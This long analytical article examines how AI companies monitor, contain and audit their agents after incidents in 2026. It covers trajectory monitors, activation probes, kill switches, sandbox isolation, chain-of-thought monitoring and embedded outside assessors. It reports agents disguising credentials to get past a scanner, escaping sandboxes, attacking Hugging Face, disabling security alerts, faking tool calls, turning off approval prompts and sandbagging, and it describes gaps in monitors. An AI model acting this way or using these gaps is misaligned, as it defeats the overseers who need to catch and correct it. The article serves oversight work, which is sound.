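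Perplexity is appealing because a company can measure it precisely during pre-training, before the model has learned to act as an agent. But the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was large in practice and shifted the loss by only 0.08. Every company has its own data, and a different sample of text could easily shift the loss by more than that. Later training can also make a model much more capable without changing the loss measured during pre-training. The persistence behind the failures of 2026 probably came mostly from that later training, so a limit on perplexity alone might have allowed every model involved. Pachocki accepts that developers would need several measures and common standards for testing.

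Amodei proposes a law that would bar a new and significantly more capable model from contributing to research on its successors for 60 to 90 days. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, explains that the aim is to prevent models from building better models without human involvement. The law would also forbid companies from training or deploying models that cross set capability thresholds unless safety and security improve to match.

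A waiting period is simpler to define than a capability limit, since an inspector can count days and check which jobs used the model. It also guarantees some time for problems to appear, whatever the tests found. But it covers only one use. A model could spend the 90 days doing ordinary coding work with access to the company's repositories and Slack, where it could still do most of what OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents did in 2026.

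Tech Trenches objects that a company that has just raised $81 billion can afford such rules much more easily than a small one trying to catch up. The rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, which limits the unfairness but does not remove it. It is also awkward that Amodei wants the law to require at least 60 days of every such company but for now asks 14 of Anthropic. Competition is a reasonable explanation for the difference, but it is also his reason for not relying on companies to regulate themselves.

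## How safeguards are rebuilt for long tasks

A pause helps only if the company changes something before resuming. OpenAI built new tests from the failures of its long-running model, trained the model to retain its instructions, added a monitor that follows the whole trajectory, and made it easier for users to inspect what the model had done. After the attack on Hugging Face, it extended monitoring to training and evaluations, isolated its research systems, and built a central way to stop jobs. OpenAI calls this defence in depth, in which no single safeguard has to be perfect as long as they don't all fail together.

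### Tests built from real failures

An incident-derived evaluation recreates a situation in which a model misbehaved, with similar instructions, tools and obstacles, and defines what counts as a failure. The developer can then run the evaluation many times on every new version of the model. A test based on the NanoGPT episode might give an agent a result to report, two conflicting instructions about where to report it, and a sandbox that blocks one of the destinations.

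Conduct tests derived from incidents involve less guesswork because nobody has to imagine the situation first. OpenAI writes that an evaluation should match real use in the mix and length of its tasks. It also found that improving a model on the incident-derived tests made it behave more safely in real use. That is the right thing to check, but OpenAI published no figures.

The collection has grown since July. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, from December 2026, lists the company's tests of its GPT-6.2 models, including whether agents attack systems outside their task, mislead users about obstacles, exceed their permissions, or carry out unauthorised requests from other agents. Few testers would have thought to test how agents respond to one another's requests before July, when agents on an improvised message board persuaded one another to carry out an attack.

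The developer risks fixing the known failures and little else. Training on the NanoGPT test could teach a model to stop and ask when a connection is blocked, or just to leave GitHub alone. Either model would get a perfect score on the test. To tell them apart, a developer can keep some incidents out of training and use them only for testing. If the model improves on the incidents it trained on but not on the others, it has learned to handle those specific incidents without learning the general rule. OpenAI's July post does not mention any such split.

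The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, praises OpenAI for taking the model offline but thinks the incidents share an underlying cause, which is that the model will get around its restrictions to finish a task even when the user obviously would not want that. Learning from deployment works if it leads the company to this cause, but not if the company uses each incident to "patch the marginal issue over and over".

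OpenAI's later work partly answers this objection. The company now gives "auditor" agents a lot of computing power to search for ways a model might misbehave. An auditor changes the task or the environment, watches how the model responds and adapts its next attempt. These audits have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, trying to cross sandbox boundaries to recover lost data, and inventing replacement records without telling the user. When an audit exposes a gap in the fixed tests, OpenAI builds a new test for it, so the company no longer has to wait for an incident. However, the auditors are AI models too and may miss some problems.

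OpenAI found that models that do a lot of "metagaming", which roughly means reasoning about how someone will judge them, respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable fixed tests. People usually expect evaluation awareness to make models behave better in tests. But a model might ignore a warning in a test because it thinks the tester wants to see whether it can finish the task. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use, so the tests are more reliable for comparing two models than for estimating how often either will misbehave.

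### Training a model to retain its instructions

OpenAI's models remembered instructions less well on long runs, so the company trained the long-running model specifically to remember them. It reports that the model then stayed aligned for longer.

An agent could lose an instruction in at least two ways. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), so an agent on a long job summarises its earlier work when the window fills up. If the summary leaves out a rule from the first message, the agent no longer has it. The rule can also stay in the window but stop influencing the agent when it is surrounded by hundreds of thousands of tokens of code and error messages. OpenAI does not say which of these it observed, or how it trained against them.

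Better memory would not have prevented all of the long-running model's failures. When it disguised a credential, it wrote that it wanted to get around the scanner, so it had not forgotten the restriction. In the NanoGPT episode it had two conflicting instructions and followed one of them. Even if it remembered both, it would still have had to choose between them.

A model can also remember an instruction and apply it too widely. OpenAI's December post describes a case in which a user told an agent not to send Slack messages. The agent took this to cover notifications from a monitoring system and disabled security alerts. This may be one of the incidents in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026), which reports that agents weakened or switched off monitoring alerts during two internal coding tasks. In October OpenAI had no "satisfying explanation"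 for the incidents and was checking whether its models tend to avoid being monitored. A misread instruction is a more reassuring explanation than such a tendency, and it is believable for a single case.

### Watching the whole trajectory

Older safeguards for agents approve or block one action at a time, and prompt the user about sensitive ones. The monitor that OpenAI added for its long-running model reviews everything the agent has done so far and assesses where the sequence is heading, so it can use information that a single action does not contain, such as an instruction from hours earlier or a comment by the agent explaining its plan.

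If the monitor detects that the agent may be bypassing a restriction, it pauses the session and alerts the user. The user reads what happened and can let the work continue if the alarm was false. The March 2026 monitor checked sessions only after the agent had finished.

This design relies heavily on the user's judgement. The person who gets the alert is usually the one who wants the job done, and may have to judge hours of work from a summary or a long log. OpenAI deliberately made the first version cautious and has since tuned it to interrupt less often. Some such tuning is necessary because employees who have dismissed many false alarms are unlikely to read the next one carefully. OpenAI has not published how often the monitor interrupts people or how often they overrule it.

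A training run or an automated test has no user to ask, and the attack on Hugging Face began in one. *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a multi-stage system that OpenAI introduced in August for such runs and tests. Small classifiers examine the model's internal activations at every token it produces. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which check the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour or attempts to bypass safeguards.

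OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. The requirement covered all reinforcement learning and all evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. After 7 August it also covered every use of Astra with tools. The company estimated that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power the monitored models use to generate output.

### Why rare failures produce mostly false alarms

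Suppose that agents produce 100,000 trajectories, 10 of which contain serious misconduct. A monitor catches 90 percent of the serious cases and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of the others. It finds 9 of the 10, but it also flags 0.005 × 99,990, or about 500, harmless trajectories. The share of alarms that are real is

9 / (9 + 500) ≈ 1.8 percent

If each alarm takes 15 minutes to check, people spend about 127 hours finding 9 cases. Catching the tenth case would hardly change the share of alarms that are real. That share depends mainly on how often the monitor flags harmless trajectories. If it flagged only 0.05 percent of them, about 15 percent of its alarms would be real.

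The share of alarms that are real also falls as models improve. If better training cut the serious cases from 10 to 1, the original monitor would still raise about 500 false alarms, and only about 0.2 percent of its alarms would be real. Staff would then have good reason to expect any given alarm to be false, and might dismiss the real one.

A second check helps. Suppose that a slower, more careful reviewer examines the 509 flagged trajectories, keeps 90 percent of the real cases and dismisses 98 percent of the false ones:

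| | Real cases | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the monitor | 9 | 500 | 1.8% |
| After the reviewer | 8.1 | 10 | 45% |

However, the two stages together catch 81 percent of the serious cases instead of 90, and four such stages would catch 66 percent. These figures hold only if the stages make independent mistakes. If the reviewer is a similar model reading the same text, it will probably make the same mistakes and so dismiss fewer of the false alarms than the table shows.

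### OpenAI's four layers

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, published on 29 October 2026, describes a system like this. The numbers come from NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* and *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face* (2026), from the Spanish-language technology site Diario TI.

The process starts with activation probes, which take little compute and are deliberately set to raise many false alarms. OpenAI also sends the next layer a random 5 percent of the activity the probes don't flag, because it is still studying whether they detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment. This sample rarely stops an individual failure, since 95 percent of what the probes miss still goes through, but it can reveal a type of failure they repeatedly miss. If the probes missed 200 similar cases in a month, the sample would contain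 about 10 of them.

Next, a reviewing model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. For frontier reinforcement learning and the staff's Codex sessions, this reviewer is used without the probes. It checks them at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to free up space. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes, which matters most for long tasks, where a turn can last for hours.

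If the reviewer flags something, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened. It can read the monitored agent's full history, look up what an evaluation was for and run code in isolation to test the evidence. OpenAI has separate investigators for security, where someone may need to intervene, and for alignment, where even harmless behaviour may deserve study. For sensitive work, a further investigation compares the monitored agent's record with evidence that agent did not write, such as network logs. This is a sensible response to METR's finding that some transcripts from the Hugging Face attack contained faked tool calls.

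For models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI monitors every reinforcement learning run, every evaluation and every environment with tools. High-priority alerts usually reach the security and training teams within 15 minutes, and some critical ones pause the work automatically.

False alarms limit how OpenAI can respond to alerts. Diario TI reports that only alerts about frontier training can wake someone at night. For most other work, OpenAI pages people only during business hours, and it has switched paging off for its staff's Codex sessions. So security responders are slowest to hear of problems when employees use agents for everyday work. An employee is often present in those sessions and may notice a problem, but the sessions are monitored because employees miss things. OpenAI is working on a safeguard that would pause an activity if nobody dismisses a critical alert about it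 within 30 minutes.

OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and synthetic transcripts. Monitors based on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than those based on Terra and Luna, two other models in the series, although OpenAI says it had tuned the instructions for Sol. It did not publish the detection rates, so nobody outside the company can replace the invented 90 and 0.5 percent with real numbers.

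METR and Redwood Research tested the system in July and August, before most of these changes. They found that about 10 percent of the Codex traffic that OpenAI meant to monitor may have gone unreviewed between May and July. METR first reported that OpenAI had fixed all the weaknesses, then corrected this on 29 October because one fix was still in progress.

### Stopping a job

Detection is of little use if OpenAI cannot stop the agent. Its research jobs run on many different programs that change often, so the company could not rely on each program to shut itself down properly. On 9 November it announced Control Room, a central service that controls whether a job may continue to use a model.

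Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains how it works:

1. A researcher starts a job, and the job gets a unique number from Control Room.
2. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends this number to the software that runs the model.
3. That software checks with Control Room whether the job still has permission.
4. If a person or a monitor has ordered a stop, the software refuses, and the model produces nothing more for that job.

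This happens within 35 seconds of the order to stop. The delay occurs because the software stores permissions briefly instead of checking them for every request. OpenAI wants to reduce the delay to zero.

If Control Room fails, no job gets any model output until it is working again. Engineers call this "failing closed". According to The Insider, a Russian news site, the rule first applied to research on frontier models, and OpenAI planned to extend it to the rest within days. One fault can therefore halt research across the company, but without the rule, agents would keep running while nobody could stop them. OpenAI also keeps checking for models that run outside the system.

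A stop only prevents new output. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the research process around the model may continue to run. A stop also cannot recover data that an agent has already sent. CIOL adds that OpenAI has not published independent test results, or figures on how often it has used Control Room or how many stops were mistaken.

### Why detection matters more than the 35 seconds

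The time an agent has to do damage is the sum of several delays:

total delay = time to detect + time to decide + time to stop

The 35 seconds cover only the stop itself. In the September incident, in which an agent in training reached an outside chatbot, the monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later. Stopping the agent through Control Room would add about half a minute to those 18 minutes, plus the time the person needed to decide.

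The attack on Hugging Face gives a rough idea of how many actions agents could take during each delay. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions in two and a half days, or nearly 5 a minute. At that pace, agents would take about 150 actions if detection took 30 minutes, and about 3 more in the 35 seconds needed to stop them. Detecting the breach after 15 minutes instead would prevent about 75 actions, far more than eliminating the stopping time would.

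An average pace doesn't reflect the worst cases, because an agent can delete a folder or publish a file in under a second. A monitor that reads the record afterwards can't prevent this, however fast it is. For such actions, the company depends on limiting what the agent can access or checking the action before it happens.

### Training without live internet access

OpenAI therefore also limited what its models can reach during research. Help Net Security lists the changes from August: stronger isolation for unvetted code, tighter network limits, fewer permanent privileges, and the removal of shared services that might be vulnerable, like the one agents had used as a message board in July. The strictest controls applied to Astra and other cybersecurity work. Meeting the new standards took a lot of engineering and delayed research, and OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the secured systems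 first.

Since October, OpenAI has trained its frontier models without live internet access. It said in November that it keeps testing the barrier by having teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet, escape their boundaries or contact agents they should be isolated from. Repeated testing is better than a single test because a barrier that holds against one generation of models may not hold against the next, but it can only reveal weaknesses that those teams are able to find.

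A model trained in isolation, on stored copies of web pages, first encounters the live internet, real colleagues and the company's real systems when staff start using it. Developers therefore get less warning from training of how it will behave there. Isolation also cannot continue in internal deployment, because the agent needs access to the repository and to Slack to be useful.

### Evidence from replayed incidents

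OpenAI has twice replayed past incidents to see what the new safeguards would have done. It ran the first replay, on a small set of the long-running model's failures, before restoring access to that model. The safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions and missed only ones that OpenAI judged low-severity.

OpenAI's July post gives neither the number of replays nor the share of actions the safeguards caught before or after the rebuild. If the set was small, even a perfect result would be weak evidence of a low miss rate. For example, if the safeguards caught all of 20 serious actions, they could still miss up to 14 percent of such actions in future, with 95 percent confidence, even if those resembled the original 20.

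One of the missed actions shows how hard it is to grade severity. The model needed a command-line tool for Linear, a project-tracking service. To get to it, the model started a second Codex session with the usual approval requests turned off, which wasn't necessary. Nothing bad happened, so the low grade is understandable. But the second agent could act without one of the safeguards OpenAI counts on, and a habit of doing this would be serious in a session with wider access.

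In October, OpenAI described the other replay, of the attack on Hugging Face, and this time gave figures. The new monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox. In the real incident, the break-in at Hugging Face came more than 30 hours after the agents first left, so responders would probably have had time to act. Diario TI points out that OpenAI ran the reconstruction itself and that no outsider has published a check of it.

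The replay also assumes that people would have acted on the alert, which the on-call team failed to do in June. The 30-minute rule for pausing a run addresses this failure, but the replay does not test whether tired people would follow it.

The September incident is stronger evidence because the monitors caught a live failure in 15 minutes, though nobody had tuned them to detect it. It is still a single success, and OpenAI's account could include a failure that the monitors missed only if someone found it another way.

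### Safety cases for training

At the end of September, OpenAI published guidelines for combining these measures in a safety case. A safety case has to start from the claim that the activity is safe enough and show why the evidence supports it. This makes missing evidence easier to see than in an ordinary safety review, where a team may work through a list of tests and find that the model passed.

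OpenAI's guidelines rest on alignment training, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarises the main recommendations. Developers should clean their training data, by hand as well as with agents, so that models aren't rewarded for cheating. They should track whether models recognise tests, and should set thresholds that block a run. They should repeatedly attack their own sandboxes and every service a model can reach during training, including the store of web pages. They should keep agents' transcripts in storage that nobody can edit, and monitor runs live with a system that can page someone and pause the run.

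Put as an argument, the claim is that serious harm requires the model to attempt something harmful, the containment to fail and the monitors to miss it in time. If these were independent, the risk would be

risk = P(attempt) × P(containment fails) × P(monitors miss it)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model tries to escape its sandbox in 1 run in 100, the sandbox fails against 1 attempt in 100, and the monitor misses 1 escape in 10. If these failures are independent, the risk per run is 1 in 100,000. But a model that is good enough at hacking to escape may also be better at hiding from a monitor, and persistence makes both an attempt and an escape more likely. If a common cause makes all three layers fail together in 1 run in 2,000, the true risk is about 50 times as high. In July, agents tried to escape, the sandbox failed, and no monitor was reading their reasoning. In September,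 agents again tried to escape and the sandbox again failed, but the monitor worked. A good safety case would have to list the layers and also argue that they fail for different reasons.

The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal deployment, where a safety case would have to deal with employees' real permissions and an unpredictable mix of tasks. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already proposed that safety cases could inform decisions about internal deployment. By November, OpenAI had begun requiring an approved safety case before Control Room runs any research job in which a model works as an agent.

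OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration, and it is not clear how strict the approval is. A company that runs very large numbers of research jobs could easily end up with a standard form that everyone fills in the same way. OpenAI plans to use its adversarial audits as a main source of evidence, which would help because auditors can find evidence that contradicts what people wrote on the form.

### The weak point: reading the chain of thought

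Monitoring, and any safety case built on it, depends heavily on what models write in their chain of thought. When the long-running model got past the credential scanner, it openly described what it was doing in its chain of thought, so a monitor could catch the behaviour just by reading it.

In March 2026 there was good reason to think this would last. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports on a test in which models had to follow instructions about their chain of thought, such as answering a question about genetics without using the word "chromosome" in their reasoning. GPT-5.4 Thinking succeeded in 0.3 percent of cases when its reasoning was 10,000 characters long. The best of more than 13 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached 36.1 percent. Models did worse when their reasoning was longer, and reinforcement learning reduced the ability more than tenfold. A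 model that cannot keep a single word out of its reasoning would probably struggle to hide a plan there, and more training seemed to make hiding harder.

By October OpenAI had changed its view. According to Diario TI, it now says that advanced models, including GPT-6 Astra, have gained more control over what their chain of thought reveals. A clean chain of thought from Astra is therefore weaker evidence than one from GPT-5.4, though this control does not mean that Astra is hiding anything.

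If a model loses reward during training whenever its reasoning reveals misconduct, it can learn to stop the misconduct or to stop mentioning it. OpenAI has seen agents stop mentioning it, so the company leaves the reward unchanged when a monitor flags a training sample, and keeps the sample in training. Its September guidelines add that automated graders should not see the reasoning at all.

Under this rule, if an agent cheats and the grader misses it, the agent is rewarded, even when OpenAI knows about the cheating from a monitor. The reward makes the same kind of cheating more likely. OpenAI can repair the task or improve the grader for later runs, as long as the grader scores the agent's actions and not its reasoning. The rule is probably still the better choice, because a model that cheats openly is easier to correct than one that has learned to hide its cheating.

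A candid chain of thought can also mislead a monitor. Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) reports that METR examined an incident involving Claude Mythos 5 and found that Anthropic's monitor flagged about 1 percent of the model's actions with access to its reasoning, but about 50 percent without it. The reasoning apparently justified the actions well enough that the monitor did not flag them. This is only one incident, and a monitor without access to the reasoning would have missed the cases in which the reasoning revealed the plan. A developer could run both kinds of monitor and review anything that either one flags, though this would produce more false alarms.

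Activation probes could also help, since they do not depend on what the model writes. But OpenAI is still finding out how well they detect unfamiliar misconduct, and it does not use them on its staff's Codex sessions. The comparison with network logs does not depend on the model's reasoning either, but it comes late in the process, usually only after a model that reads the reasoning has found something suspicious.

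### How Anthropic's measures compare

In June 2026 Google DeepMind proposed judging a monitoring system by its coverage, ability to detect misconduct and response time. OpenAI and Anthropic look quite different on these measures.

OpenAI had wider monitoring coverage than Anthropic by October. Anthropic wrote in its August risk report, which has data up to 15 July, that most high-risk internal use takes place where monitors can see it, but it gave no percentages. The company reviewed some of its traffic only by sampling 0.2 percent of it, and its cybersecurity incidents happened in that traffic. At that rate, even with four incidents, the chance that the sample includes at least one is under 1 percent. On 31 August Anthropic announced that it had extended monitoring to most other internal work by agents.

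Anthropic has published what share of known cases one of its monitors catches and how much that share falls on long records, while OpenAI has published no such rates. Anthropic's monitors were weaker models than the ones they monitored. OpenAI's comparison of Sol with Terra and Luna suggests that weaker monitors miss some cases that stronger ones would catch, though using them avoids having a model judge a copy of itself. Both companies avoid training their models against such monitors. Anthropic, for example, has a monitor that looks for cheating in its training data, but does not use it to set rewards.

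Anthropic and OpenAI differ most in response time. Anthropic reviewed transcripts after the fact, and METR found in October that Anthropic's human reviewers were days behind. On 18 July a Claude model sent a false report to the police in Philadelphia, and Anthropic didn't find out until 28 September, 72 days later. Diario TI takes these dates from The Hacker News. OpenAI's alerts reach people within minutes, but only for work where it has paging switched on. For ordinary coding by staff, the two companies' response times may therefore be closer than their published figures suggest.

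Both have cut live internet access, in different places. OpenAI did so for frontier training, and Anthropic for all its internal evaluations.

Anthropic's November measures, a 14-day wait and a restriction on staff use of one model, limit when a new model may be used and for what. These limits still work if a monitor misses something, an advantage over a system that has to detect each failure within minutes. But the wait's usefulness depends on how fast people read the alerts. If human review runs five days behind, staff will have seen only the first nine days of the model's work when the wait ends.

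## What outside assessors and the law can check

Nearly all the evidence about internal use comes from the developers. OpenAI and Anthropic run the monitors and the replays, grade the results and choose which incidents to describe. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* notes that AI companies have often disclosed break-outs weeks or months late, sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. In September OpenAI published a framework for reporting such incidents and promised to favour disclosure, but it still decides what to report. In a paper on auditing frontier AI, Brundage et al. (2026) write that outsiders cannot reliably judge whether the leading developers' safety claims are accurate.

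Ordinary outside testing helps only a little. The evaluator sends a model tasks over the internet and reads its responses. The evaluator can learn something about the model this way, but not what permissions staff have given it or what the company's monitors have flagged. Auditing a model with public conversations has the same limit.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a review that was not tied to any public release. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models, with access to the raw chain of thought, and told it how they used and monitored AI. But METR still relied on what the companies told it, and the companies approved which non-public information it could disclose.

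### Evaluators inside the company

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, proposes that independent evaluators work inside AI companies. In an embedded assessment, evaluators get about the same access to systems, staff and documents as an employee doing similar work, usually in the company's own offices. Other industries already have such arrangements. The American nuclear regulator stations at least two resident inspectors at every plant, and federal examiners are permanently on site at the largest banks.

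The argument is that the risks of internal use depend on a company's live systems, which change constantly. A developer could build a copy for outside evaluators, but the evaluators would struggle to check its accuracy. METR's three weeks at Anthropic in March 2026 support this. METR's evaluator found that changing a single setting could make Anthropic's system misclassify an agent's traffic, so that monitors would probably never read it. A bug also caused the monitors to miss subagents' work entirely. METR called the first flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, and someone who only sent prompts to the model would have found neither flaw.

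Companies may hesitate to give outside evaluators access because the evaluators could overhear trade secrets and later join a rival, or a court could order them to hand over their notes. Charnock and colleagues suggest company laptops, escorts, and a waiting period before an evaluator may work for a competitor, like the one-year restriction on some senior bank examiners. They think companies will largely have to accept embarrassing findings, because the purpose of an assessment is to find problems.

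Cost also limits outside investigations, and few organisations are able to do them. METR and Redwood Research spent only six days at OpenAI on the Hugging Face attack, but their AI-assisted analysis used about $400,000 of computing credits.

Charnock and colleagues set out seven questions that a company and its evaluators have to settle:

| Question | Options | What the paper recommends |
|---|---|---|
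| What do evaluators examine? | Monitoring; security controls and permissions; alignment | At least these three areas |
| How do they gather information? | From systems, staff and documents | From all of them, with access like that of comparable employees |
| How long do they stay? | A fixed period, a flexible one, or continuously | Continuously |
| When do they come? | By invitation, on a schedule, after set events, or unannounced | If they cannot stay continuously, on a schedule and after major changes or incidents |
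| On what terms? | Rules on access, security, independence and legal protection | Terms agreed in advance, with a reason for every refusal of access |
| What do they publish? | Nothing, a notice, a summary or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every three months |
| Who hears about serious problems? | Nobody in particular, a senior employee, the board or the government | A senior employee, then the board, and in time the government |

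The case for keeping evaluators at a company continuously is fairly strong. A company that chooses when to invite evaluators can pick a moment when it expects a good result, and one that knows the date can prepare for it. A finding about monitoring can also be out of date within weeks. But evaluators who spend years in a company's offices may adopt its views. Charnock and colleagues suggest that the evaluators' colleagues from outside the company review the findings periodically.

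### What to examine first

To assess monitoring, evaluators would check how much agent activity the monitors cover, how much misconduct they catch, and whether anyone acts on the alerts in time. A high coverage figure for one kind of work can be misleading, as OpenAI's figure for staff coding was, because it leaves out other work such as cybersecurity tests. An embedded evaluator can send trial activity through the live system and see what the monitors flag.

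Evaluators could also test whether a monitor should see the agent's reasoning. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR found that this access raised the average catch rate from 52 to 80 percent. It had the opposite effect in the incident with Claude Mythos 5, so whether access helps may depend on the model and the kind of misconduct. Anthropic acknowledges that it has not extensively evaluated what happens after an alert, when a model summarises the flagged activity and people review it.

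To test security controls and permissions, evaluators would tell capable models to escape from the company's real sandboxes, measure how long a successful escape goes unnoticed, and check whether agents hold logins that their tasks do not require. Charnock and colleagues knew of no embedded assessment that had tried this. Such testing is feasible, since OpenAI later ran break-out tests on its own systems and found many weaknesses. It would be especially useful for judging internal use, because an agent's permissions determine how much harm a mistake can do.

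For alignment, evaluators would test versions of a model saved during training as well as the finished one. Charnock and colleagues cite work by Apollo Research in which scheming-related behaviour increased during training and could then become hidden, because the model stopped writing out such reasoning or learned to phrase it innocently. Tests of the finished model would miss it. They also cite a reward-seeking Anthropic model known as "Hacker-Opus". Anthropic's automated alignment tests did not detect severe misalignment in it, so an outsider who saw only those results would have had little reason to worry. Yet the model was strongly inclined to join a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack.

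### OpenAI's four assessors

In September 2026 Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI. On 16 November the company announced agreements with four organisations. ITPro reports that OpenAI linked the programme to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement in which it had accepted independent assessment of its safety controls.

METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors missed. It can sample saved versions of the model, records of the model's attempts at tasks, and monitoring records. METR sets its own priorities within that run. OpenAI and METR also planned a broader assessment of the monitors but had not yet agreed on its scope.

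Transluce, a research lab, will spend six weeks examining the quality and coverage of the alignment tests OpenAI runs after training. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, according to thezvi. A second assessment of about eight weeks is planned for early 2027 and is meant to include how test results affect release decisions.

Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. It will publish some findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. thezvi thinks this looks much like contract work, which is fair, although the work may well be useful.

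Apollo has the assignment closest to the subject of internal use. A team of six will work within OpenAI for four months and assess four claims:

1. Training did not give models an incentive for subversion, meaning covert work against their developer's intentions.
2. Strong evaluations and adversarial testing do not bring out subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
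4. If a model did attempt it, the reasoning behind the attempt would be detectable.

A single clear case would disprove the third claim, but clean records cannot fully prove it, because Apollo will work from monitoring systems and the behaviour they have flagged, and those systems may have missed a successful act of subversion. The third claim therefore depends heavily on the fourth, which is in some doubt. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra, when told to, can deliberately underperform on tests and evade monitors built to catch this. The finding shows that the model can do this, not that it tends to, but it makes a clean monitoring record less convincing.

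If Apollo defines "subversion" as covert conduct, the term also excludes the long-running model's open evasion of the credential scanner and most of the overstepping that OpenAI's and Anthropic's monitors have found in staff use. All four claims could then be true of a model that regularly and openly breaks restrictions. METR's first assessment covers misaligned behaviour more broadly, but in a training run. Unless the second METR assessment measures how often agents overstep in employees' everyday work, no assessor has that specific task.

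### What Apollo may publish

Apollo plans two public reports. The first will cover what training rewarded, and the second will cover test results, staff use and whether subversion would be noticed. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them.

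A stricter rule applies to what employees tell Apollo. Apollo may publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week. If the logs do not show this and OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined and how this limits its conclusions, but not what the engineer said.

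These terms are still better than those METR and Redwood Research had for their pilot review of OpenAI's monitors, which ran from 21 July to 11 August. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. The evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, so readers could not tell how much was missing.

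### The dispute over access

Many researchers think the programme falls well short of Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says the assessors have very narrow scopes, only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, and none can read the company's Slack. Apollo may speak freely only with staff whom OpenAI has approved, and must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches it.

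Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can in many cases approve the members of the assessors' teams, and can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. The magazine is not a neutral observer, because its parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but OpenAI's own announcement supports part of the criticism. In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledges that METR's assignment is "less expansive" than the alignment assessment METR had proposed.

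Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for the evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to drop quietly. OpenAI had recently fired him and two other safety researchers. thezvi writes that the stated reason was that they had improperly shared information during an outside collaboration on safety. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they may make other employees more careful about what they tell an assessor.

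OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, says assessors get deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, which were chosen because they matter most to the claims being assessed. Assessors can also ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list.

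The critics are right that this is not employee-like access, but how much that matters depends on the question. To find out whether training rewarded cheating, an assessor needs training data and saved models, which OpenAI is providing. But in June, before the Hugging Face attack, an alert reached the on-call team, which advised letting the run continue. Monitoring records alone would show the alert, but not why nobody stopped the agents. To explain a decision like that, an assessor would need to read messages and talk to the people involved. thezvi also objects that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

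### Anthropic's pledge

In September, Dario Amodei made a more specific pledge than Altman's. He promised an outside team desks in Anthropic's offices, company laptops, permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's internal risk assessors, and "ongoing access". METR was already working there when he published the pledge, and stayed until the end of October.

METR's eleven-week stay was far longer than its three weeks in March. Delays in human review, like those METR found at Anthropic, are hard to discover without seeing the review process. But a stay with an end date is not by itself ongoing access. Anthropic will have kept the pledge only if evaluators remain, or return, without negotiating each visit.

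### Government testers and voluntary guidance

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tests models from outside. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on 12 October 2026, AISI says that risks now arise during development, so a check before public release comes too late to address them. AISI has also had an incident of its own, in which Claude Mythos 5 attempted an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, which targets software that others will install. AISI published its investigation into why this happened on 23 October. Outside evaluators who run agents therefore need good containment as much as developers do.

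AISI cannot demand access to a model. It receives models under voluntary agreements, according to the Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. In September AISI said Anthropic had made clear that nobody outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. The White House had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US had reviewed them. By October AISI was testing the latest generation again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

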